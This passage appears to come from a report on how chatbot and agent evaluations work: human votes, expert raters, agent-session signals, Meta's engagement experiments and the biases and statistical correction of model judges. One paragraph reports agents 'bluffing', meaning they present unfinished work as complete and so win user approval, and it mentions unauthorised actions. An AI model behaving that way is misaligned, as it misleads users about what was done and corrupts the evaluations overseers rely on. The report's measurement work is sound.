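Hard prompts take work to find or write. An expert needed three to eight hours to prepare each MKA task, including a model solution and the criteria, so the whole set took between 600 and 1,600 hours. A second expert then reviewed each task. Hard prompts also tend to need raters with specialist knowledge. The result describes only hard work, which may matter little to someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

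### Expert raters

Expert judges can reduce noise by noticing faults that other people miss. They may also change what the test measures, since specialists and ordinary users can want different things from the same answer.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had experts compare reviews of academic papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside academics to comment on papers before their authors submit them to a journal. The study included 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers.

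OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews first. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the verdict stayed the same, to guard against a preference for whichever review came first. GPT-5.5 chose Claude's review in 132 of the 134 pairs and gave no consistent verdict in the other two.

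Three former editors of leading journals then judged ten randomly selected pairs each. According to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, they did not know that one review in each pair came from a model. They chose Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgments. Random choices would favor Claude 26 or more times in only about three of 100,000 such tests, though judgments by the same editor are not fully independent.

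Thirty judgments were enough because the difference was large. If the true win rate had been 55%, the editors would have needed to read about 1,050 pairs to detect the difference reliably. The study also compared a model with people, so it does not show that editors could separate two leading models.

According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the editors had not read the papers, so despite their expertise they often could not have known whether a criticism was correct. They do seem to have preferred the more accurate reviews. When the study checked claims against the papers, it counted 5.5% of the assessments as wrong in the reviews Claude had written without web access, compared with 15.9% in the human reviews.

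In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) relays the objection that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' fields. He also relays a complaint that nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a wide range that includes purely qualitative studies. If the editors were not specialists, they were judging qualities such as thoroughness and tone, which a good editor can recognise in any field. Their judgments would still be useful, but they would be weaker evidence of whether a review's advice was sound.

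Having editors check the reviews against the paper would have cost much more. An editor can compare two reviews of a couple of pages each in a few minutes, but reading the paper first might take hours. An evaluator who hires experts has to decide whether to pay for that time.

### Longer tasks with results that people can try

Longer tasks give a weaker model more opportunities to fail. Suppose model X gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and model Y 98%, and one mistake ruins the result. Suppose also that raters prefer a working result to a broken one, and otherwise choose at random.

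| Steps in the task | X succeeds | Y succeeds | X's win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 50.5% | 105,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 54.4% | 1,400 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 62.0% | 180 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 50.3% | 250,000 |

At 50 steps, the test needs nearly 600 times fewer votes than at one step. Even if each comparison cost 60 times as much, the 50-step test would cost about a tenth as much overall. But a task can also be too long, because at 500 steps both models almost always fail and raters again choose at random.

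This example is simpler than real tasks, in which a good model may notice and correct its mistakes. It still shows how a longer task can enlarge a small difference in reliability, and why an evaluator has to keep adjusting the difficulty as models improve.

Letting people run the result also reduces noise, because anyone can see when a button does nothing. This may partly explain why Arena's front-end ranking separated its top two models so clearly from the rest. In July 2026, Arena extended this kind of test to complete applications with databases, user accounts and connections to other services (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). Such applications can fail in ways that a web page cannot. For example, a shopping site might look finished but lose every order when the customer logs out.

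Raters need time to find such failures, though. Someone who looks only at the home page may prefer the application with the better colours. Professional documents take even longer to examine, as in GDPval's hour-long comparisons.

### Questions about specific criteria

An evaluator can also replace the question "Which is better?" with questions that have definite answers. Singh, Yogin and colleagues tested how consistently people could apply MKA's criteria by having three experts independently grade one model's work on each of 50 tasks. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict on a criterion 99.8% of the time, compared with 71% for whole pieces of work in GDPval.

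Agreement was so high because each criterion states what a correct answer must contain, such as a particular figure within a given tolerance, which left the experts little to interpret. The researchers also studied only the more important criteria, so agreement on minor points of formatting could be lower.

Asking for specific faults does not produce such agreement on its own. When people mark translation errors, they have to find the errors themselves and decide where each begins and ends. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the overlap between two people's marks was at most 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical marks. Specific criteria also fail to reduce noise when raters cannot tell from the answer whether the model met them, as may have happened with safety in HUMAINE.

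Pass-or-fail criteria also change what the test measures. One MKA task asks for a workbook that ranks which departments lose staff to which others. The criteria can cover the rankings, the layout and the company logo, but they are less suited to judging whether a manager would understand the workbook at a glance, or whether it shows an important pattern that the task's author had not thought of. Two workbooks that met the same criteria would get the same score, even if every manager preferred one of them.

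Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts. In MKA, experts gave every criterion a weight from 1 to 5. If one report has a wrong total and the other is missing three labels, those weights determine which scores higher. In a pairwise comparison, each rater decides how much each flaw matters.

A test with high agreement may still fail to separate the best models. MKA's top three models were statistically tied on the harder criteria. Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 points behind to 5.5 ahead. The main source of uncertainty was the choice of tasks, since each model did better on some tasks than on others. To detect a 2.2-point lead with 90% power, the benchmark would need about 1,150 tasks, which would take experts between 3,400 and 9,200 hours to write.

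Criteria are therefore most useful for a test whose main problem is disagreement between raters. They cost a lot to write, but the evaluator can reuse them for each new model. Careful grading still takes longer than a vote, as it did for the lawyers in JudgmentBench.

### Tools that help raters check

A rater who would not spend ten minutes checking a list of dates might check it if software found the sources in ten seconds. Such tools should reduce noise and weaken the influence of style, because more votes would depend on whether the answers were right. The Berkeley students' higher agreement after using a search engine is consistent with this, though they also differed from Arena's visitors in other ways.

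There is little direct evidence of how much newer tools help people compare chatbot answers. A fair test would give the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups of raters, only one of which had the tool, and see whether that group agreed more closely with careful expert checks. Agreement within the group would not be enough, because if the tool wrongly marked a true statement as false, many raters might reject the same good answer, and collecting more of their votes would not correct the mistake.

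Since July 2026, Arena has offered a ranking that combines people's preferences with the factual accuracy of the answers. This helps readers who care about accuracy, but voters still judge the answers without extra help. The combined ranking changes what is measured without trying to improve the votes as a checking tool would.

Tools could also try out software for a rater. In November 2026 Arena described agents that operate an application to evaluate it. Arena presented them as independent judges, but a similar agent could give a human rater a list of the buttons that failed. The rater could then use the time saved for questions the agent can't answer, such as whether the application is pleasant to use.

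### Watching people at work

Arena's agent ranking, launched in June 2026, drops the pairwise vote. A visitor gives a single agent a job, such as debugging a program or researching a market, and the site chooses the model at random. Without random assignment, people might give their hardest jobs to the model they trusted most, which would make that model look worse than it is.

The agent and the visitor may exchange hundreds of messages. From these sessions Arena now takes four measures, which it calls signals, according to its guide to Agent Mode:

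- how often users confirm that the agent has finished the task
- how often their praise outweighs their complaints
- how often the agent's next response satisfies a user who has corrected it
- how quickly the agent recovers after a computer command fails through its own mistake

According to Arena's description of the method, the original version also counted attempts to use tools that did not exist. For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse a model does than the average model. The headline score, called net improvement, is the plain average of these estimates.

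This ranking can show large differences between models that are close on text. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家 listed Fable 5.2 first among agents with a net improvement of 27.4%, and Opus 5.5 second with 19.1%. Fable's margin of error was 3 points either way. On the text ranking for the same week, Opus was three rating points ahead of Fable. Opus had a different reasoning setting on each ranking, which may account for part of the difference.

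The wider gap does not show that the agent ranking is a better measure of the same quality. Agents do longer and harder work than chatbots, which should enlarge the true difference between models. The signals also reward other things, such as recovering from a failed command, which a text voter never sees. Averaging the four signals equally is also only one possible choice, and it gives a model that is 20 points above average on one signal and average on the other three the same score as a model that is 5 points above average on all four.

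A large number of sessions also helps. The site handled 128,244 agent sessions in one week before the launch, or about 4,300 per model if split equally among 30 models. If every session had ended with a clear success or failure, and about half had succeeded, that would be enough to detect a difference of 3.5 percentage points between two models' success rates. Many users probably leave without giving a verdict, so the smallest detectable difference is likely to be larger.

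Each user sees only one agent, so differences in strictness between users do not cancel out as they would if each user compared two answers. Random assignment keeps these differences from favouring any model on average, but they still add noise.

Running the models is expensive too. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* lists median costs per task of $6.17 for Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, $0.75 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.01 for the cheapest model listed. At those rates, 4,300 tasks would cost about $27,000 for Opus 5.5 and $3,200 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

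Users can also approve unfinished work. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may thank the agent and confirm the task, so bluffing can improve two of the four signals. In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate index that covers false claims of completion and actions the user had not authorised.

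### Product experiments at Meta

Companies with large products can measure behaviour on a much bigger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was entertaining conversation, so there were no correct answers to score the model against.

Before the public launch in July 2024, Meta had annotators compare each new version with the previous one side by side. At each turn they saw one answer from each version and chose between them. The software then continued the conversation with one of the two answers at random, so that neither version would determine its direction. The new versions won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the comparisons. Detecting a true win rate of 52.5% takes about 4,200 votes, and detecting one of 50.2% takes about 660,000.

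After the launch, Meta tested eight new versions on real users. It typically assigned 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, and compared the two groups for seven days. It reported two measures:

- Breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged with the characters.
- Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

Seven of the eight versions improved on the one before. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. These are relative changes, so if users had engaged on 10% of days, an 8.8% rise would bring that to about 10.9%.

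Most of the comparisons and experiments involved different versions, and the later versions may have improved more, so the results do not establish that the experiments detected improvements that votes had nearly missed. Meta ran small experiments on three of the early versions. All showed gains, but some of the intervals included zero, so these experiments did not clearly outperform the votes either.

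Product experiments can still reveal things that a vote cannot. A joke that wins a comparison may become tiresome by the fifth day. Meta trained a model to predict people's preferences, and it ranked version 12's answers to users' prompts above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. With real users, version 12's breadth barely changed and its depth fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had fitted the chatbot too closely to the predictions.

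The two measures need to be read together, because depth can rise when a model loses users. Suppose 50 users send one message a week and 50 send nine, an average of five. If a new model drives away half of the light users, the average among those who remain rises 27%, to 6.3 messages, although nobody is writing more. Breadth would fall, which would show that the model had become less popular.

Engagement is a reasonable goal for a character meant to entertain, but it is a poor measure of quality for many other chatbots. A user may leave as soon as they get a correct answer, but send five more messages after a confusing one. Flattery can also keep people talking. To learn whether its chatbot is useful, a company would need a more direct measure, such as whether users come back with the same problem.

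## Can model judges replace human votes or reduce the number needed?

A model judge can reduce the number of human votes a test needs, but it can't yet replace them when two models are close. Its verdicts are so cheap that an evaluator can collect enough for random mistakes to matter little. But collecting more verdicts doesn't remove a systematic bias, and even a slight bias towards one model can reverse a close ranking. A sample of human votes can correct that bias. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time on an evenly matched pair, it saves about a third of the human votes.

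### How a model judge compares two answers

The evaluator shows the judge a user's request and two answers, and asks which answer is better or whether they tie. The evaluator can also have the judge score each answer separately. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that scoring is more practical with many models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. They also noted that scores may miss subtle differences between answers.

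On MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about meetings, still cites this result as a reason to trust model judges. It also cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but the scores separated only three levels of quality as judged by people.

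Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how often coarse scoring leaves two answers tied. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 Arena prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 66.5% of the pairs it scored were ties. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, 59.8% were tied when GPT-5 scored the answers, but only 3.9% when it compared them directly.

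GPT-5 was also more accurate when it compared answers directly. With ties broken at random, it would pick the better answer 80.6% of the time by direct comparison and 60.5% by scoring. It could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not record. Both figures would probably be lower for leading chatbots, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Accuracy was also measured against a stored quality score for each answer, not human votes.

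### Order, length and family

Many model judges change their verdict when the two answers are swapped. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models chose the more relevant of two search results and saw each pair in both orders. The models changed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs, and more often when the two results were closer in relevance. When a model chose the same result in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

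The models' stated probabilities were of little use for spotting these contradictions, because the model was more than 95% confident both times on about three quarters of the contradictory pairs. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie, which doubles the number of model calls. The models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger judges may be more consistent.

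Model judges also tend to prefer longer answers, as the early AlpacaEval results showed. Yu and colleagues found that shortening a text without changing its meaning lowered the relevance labels the models gave it, but lengthening it did not consistently raise them.

Correcting for length can make a judge worse if longer answers really are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction on a dataset with seven answers to each prompt. With the correction, the judge found 52% of the top two answers in the reference ranking, down from 58%. That ranking came from GPT-4, which itself favours detail, but the correction also made the judge worse on summaries that people had scored. It helped on a third dataset, where length was unrelated to quality.

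The evidence on whether model judges prefer text from their own model family is mixed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites two studies in which models rated their own answers above those of other models. Yu and colleagues cite another study that found no general preference for text written by models, even models from the same family. A judge from OpenAI may also prefer OpenAI's answers because they are better, and an evaluator needs human votes on the same pairs to find out. Using a judge from a company with no model in the comparison avoids the most obvious conflict.

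### Why high agreement can hide failure on close pairs

A judge's average agreement with people depends heavily on which pairs the evaluator includes. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% when the two answers were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of close ones, and 80% of the pairs are easy, its average agreement is 84%. That average is a poor guide to the judge's agreement on close pairs, which decide which frontier model ranks first.

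In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models as judges on Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three close rivals. They estimated how often each judge agreed with people who had chosen Claude and, separately, with people who had chosen the rival. The table combines the two rates into overall agreement.

| Claude's opponent | People chose Claude | GPT-4o mini agreed with people | GPT-5.2 agreed with people |
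|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.1% | 56% | 56% |

Each agreement figure comes from only 40 to 50 votes and could be off by about 14 points either way. Still, most are well below the 80% reported for GPT-4 in 2023, even though GPT-5.2 is a far stronger model.

Low agreement does little harm if the judge's errors favour neither model. Suppose a judge agrees with people 70% of the time, whichever model they chose. The measured preference margin then shrinks to 40% of its true size, and the test needs 6.25 times as many verdicts. A gap of 25 rating points would take 12,500 model verdicts instead of 2,000 human votes, a number most evaluators could afford.

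A judge's errors are much more damaging when they favor one model. If the judge agrees with 72% of the people who chose X and 68% of those who chose Y, it picks X 52% of the time even when people choose the two models equally often. X then appears to lead by 14 rating points, and collecting more verdicts only makes that false lead look more certain.

An evaluator cannot detect such a lean from overall agreement alone. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge with 80% agreement could give two equally popular models any split from 50–50 to 70–30, depending on which model its mistakes favor. Without more information about the mistakes, an evaluator would need 99% agreement for every model to be sure of correctly ranking two models whose win rates differ by two points. This is the worst case, and real judges usually do better.

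But model judges are sometimes heavily biased. Chen and colleagues randomly divided their data 1,000 times, and the intervals based only on model verdicts never contained the human result for Qwen with either judge. People chose Claude in 45.1% of those comparisons, while GPT-5.2's estimated error rates imply that it would choose Claude in about 56%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also found that raw model verdicts could rank Arena's models incorrectly.

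The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add uncertainty that ordinary confidence intervals leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) had three judges assess 4,676 Arena comparisons with five versions of the instructions. The 95% intervals from one judge and one version were reasonably reliable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they were narrower and only 78% contained the target value. Averaging over judges and versions improved the intervals but raised agreement with individual human votes by only 1.3 percentage points, to 69.6%.

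### When the human reference is wrong

Checking a judge against human votes shows whether it reproduces people's preferences, including their mistakes. Hosking and colleagues' workers, for example, missed most of the factual errors in confidently worded answers. A judge that caught those errors would agree with the workers less often than one that also missed them. A developer who trains a judge on such votes, or picks the judge that matches them best, builds the same weakness into the automatic test.

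Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *JudgeBench* that existing tests of judges mainly measure agreement with human preference, even though more sophisticated answers need stronger judges. For mathematics or code, an evaluator can test the judge on pairs in which one answer is known to be correct. For a long legal argument that most raters can't follow, there may be no answer key and no trustworthy vote. High agreement between two models would not show that their judgments are right, because both might have learned the same mistake.

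A judge can even reverse a ranking when the models it judges are better than it is. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model X gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks each extra correct answer as wrong and each wrong answer that matches its own as right, so X scores 95 and Y scores 85, although Y is the better model. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal happens whenever every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key to the general knowledge test MMLU scrambled the ranking of the top ten models but did not fully reverse it.

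### Correcting model verdicts with a few human votes

Evaluators can estimate a model judge's bias by asking people to vote on a random sample of the pairs it judged. The main method, prediction-powered inference, comes from a 2023 paper whose first author, Anastasios Angelopoulos, is now Arena's chief executive.

Let y be 1 when a person chooses model X and 0 when they choose Y, and let f be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The evaluator has N pairs with only a model verdict, and n pairs with both a verdict and a human vote. The estimated win rate of X is

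(average of f over the N pairs) + (average of y − f over the n pairs)

The first term is the judge's result and the second is the correction. On average the judge's lean cancels out, however large it is, so the estimate has no systematic error. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Adding more model verdicts reduces the first part to almost zero. The second part depends on the number of human votes and how often the judge disagrees with them.

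With a poor judge, this estimate can be less precise than the human votes alone. A later version therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

(average of y over the n pairs) + λ × (average of f over the N pairs − average of f over the n pairs)

A weight λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f)). The evaluator can estimate this value from the pairs that both humans and the model have judged.

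For example, suppose people vote on 500 pairs and choose X in 270, or 54%. The judge chooses X in 300 of the same pairs, or 60%, which is six points more than people did, and agrees with them on 400. On another 20,000 pairs, the judge chooses X 58% of the time. The original method gives X a win rate of 58 − 6 = 52%. Using the best weight, 0.59, gives 54 + 0.59 × (58 − 60) = 52.8%.

| Evidence used | Estimated win rate of X | 95% interval |
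|---|---|---|
| 20,000 model verdicts | 58.0% | 57.3% to 58.7% |
| 500 human votes | 54.0% | 49.6% to 58.4% |
| Both, original method | 52.0% | 48.1% to 55.9% |
| Both, best weight | 52.8% | 49.3% to 56.3% |

The model verdicts alone give a very precise result, but the human votes show that it is several points too high. Combining the two with the best weight makes the interval about a fifth narrower than with human votes alone. This is the precision that about 770 human votes would give, so the 20,000 model verdicts added as much as about 270 more human votes would have. The interval still includes 50%, so the test doesn't settle which model people prefer.

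An older correction estimates the judge's two error rates and uses them to estimate the true win rate from its verdicts. Chen and colleagues proved that this is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. On the Arena pairs, with human votes on a tenth of the comparisons, the older correction's 90% intervals were almost useless, at 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The weighted method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the human result about as often as they should.

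### How many human votes a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues showed that any such correction can save at most a share ρ² of the human votes, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human votes. Even with unlimited verdicts, each human vote provides at most as much information as 1/(1 − ρ²) votes would without the judge. In the example, ρ² is 0.36, so the correction can save at most 36% of the human votes.

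Their best-known result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human labels. More exactly, the judge's agreement with the true scores has to be at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. For instance, the model might answer 90% of exam questions correctly while the judge marks 85% of its answers correctly. The proof also assumes that:

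- every score is either 0 or 1
- the evaluator picks the items for human labelling at random
- the correction has no systematic error and uses no information about individual prompts.

The condition on accuracy doesn't fit a close pairwise comparison, where the model's score is its win rate. That rate is near 50%, and any useful judge agrees with human votes more often than that. The general limit still applies. If the two models are equally popular and the judge's errors favour neither, a judge that agrees with human votes at a rate a saves at most a fraction (2a − 1)² of the votes.

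| Judge's agreement with individual votes | Largest possible saving in human votes |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |

According to the general formula, the judges in Chen and colleagues' test could reduce the number of human votes needed on the three close pairs by between 2% and 22%. These figures are rough because the error rates were estimated from so few votes, but they suggest that the judges are far from able to replace people.

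Better judges would help, but disagreement among people also limits the saving. Suppose 84% of people favour the same answer on each prompt. Two people would then agree 73% of the time, as OpenAI's raters did in 2022. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with individual votes 84% of the time, but it could save only 46% of the votes on an evenly matched pair.

Dorner and colleagues' experiments gave similar results. When GPT-4 judged the models in MT-Bench, the largest possible saving came close to half but never reached it. On MMLU, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little.

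### Ways round the limit

The limit is higher when judging an answer is much easier than writing one. Dorner and colleagues showed that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the largest possible gain rises from twofold to fourfold. Checking whether a program runs is a task of this kind, but choosing between two good essays probably isn't.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluator can also save more votes by making stronger assumptions. An evaluator with good reason to believe that the average human score never falls as the judge's score rises can use that knowledge to get a more precise result from the same votes. This does not contradict Dorner and colleagues' proof, which assumes no such knowledge, but the result may be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

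*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) assumes that a judge's bias for or against a new model can be predicted from its biases on older ones. The method learns from human votes and the judge's verdicts on existing models, then ranks a new model using only the judge's verdicts. The paper tested it on 20 Arena models by hiding one model's human votes at a time. If the method works well, a developer could rank a model before anyone has voted on it. The method may be less reliable for a model with an unfamiliar style, because the judge may make different mistakes on it than on earlier models.

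Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended the weighted correction to whole rankings in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. Their method, PP-Rank, gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, so its verdicts can count heavily for some pairs and hardly at all for others. It also accounts for sites like Arena showing some pairs more often than others. The method could help where human votes are scarce. In October 2026, Arena had so few votes on mathematics that its top-ranked model could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

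In simulations, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% with equally precise results. It did so by choosing cheaper comparisons more often, for example by running expensive models less, so this is a different kind of saving from the one Dorner and colleagues put a limit on. A better judge reduces the number of human votes a site needs. But Sargent and colleagues also proved that if people's votes on a pair are partly unpredictable, the site can't let the share of human comparisons on that pair fall towards zero and still estimate its win rate with the usual precision.

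### Deciding when a model may stand in for a person

Researchers often report how well a model judge agrees with people, but there is no accepted level at which agreement is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with a yes-or-no result. At least three people judge the same 50 to 100 items, and the researcher then leaves out one person at a time.

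Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla judge 100 pairs of answers. The researcher sets Ana's verdicts aside and checks, for each pair, whether the model or Ana agrees better with Ben and Carla. If the model does at least as well as Ana on 78 pairs, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 82, Ana is slightly ahead. (The numbers add up to more than 100 because both count the pairs on which they do equally well.)

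The test gives the model an allowance because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 percentage points for replacing crowd workers and 20 for replacing experts. With a 20-point allowance, the model beats Ana if its 78% is significantly above 62%. The researcher repeats this for Ben and Carla, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

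Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On some datasets, such as one on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, almost all the models passed. On MT-Bench, none of them beat any of the three experts in the main results, even though GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time. A model can therefore agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did in 2023, and still fail the test.

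Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is worse than a person. The test is hard to pass when people disagree a lot, and each expert judged only about 82 MT-Bench comparisons on average. The models also date from 2024. But *AltRA-Test* (2026), which adapts the test for cases where different people judge different items, found that models still passed in only about half of its setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

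Passing the test doesn't show that a model can rank close competitors. The test checks whether the model could replace one member of a panel, with an allowance of 10 or 20 points. A judge could pass easily and still favour one company's models by two points, which is enough to change the order at the top of Arena. Evaluators can't run either test on ordinary Arena votes, because nearly every prompt has only one vote.

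### Judging research proposals

Models do worse still at some judgments that even experts find hard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. These researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then rescored the proposals. The benchmark kept only the 92 pairs for which they had strong confidence in their judgments.

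Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval for that score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model was clearly below the human estimate but may have been no better than guessing.

A LessWrong commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that Fable had used little computing and no web search. Models might do better with more computing and with web search. The commenter also calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and more time might change the experts' preferences.

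Comparing research proposals is very different from comparing chatbot answers, because a proposal's value depends on experiments that nobody has run, while a chatbot user can often tell whether an answer helped. Unlike close chatbot comparisons, the benchmark's pairs were ones on which experts had firm opinions, so the models fell short even where the human preference was fairly clear. TASTE doesn't measure how often models misjudge everyday chatbot answers, but its results are a reason not to assume that a model that writes expert-level work can also judge it as experts do.
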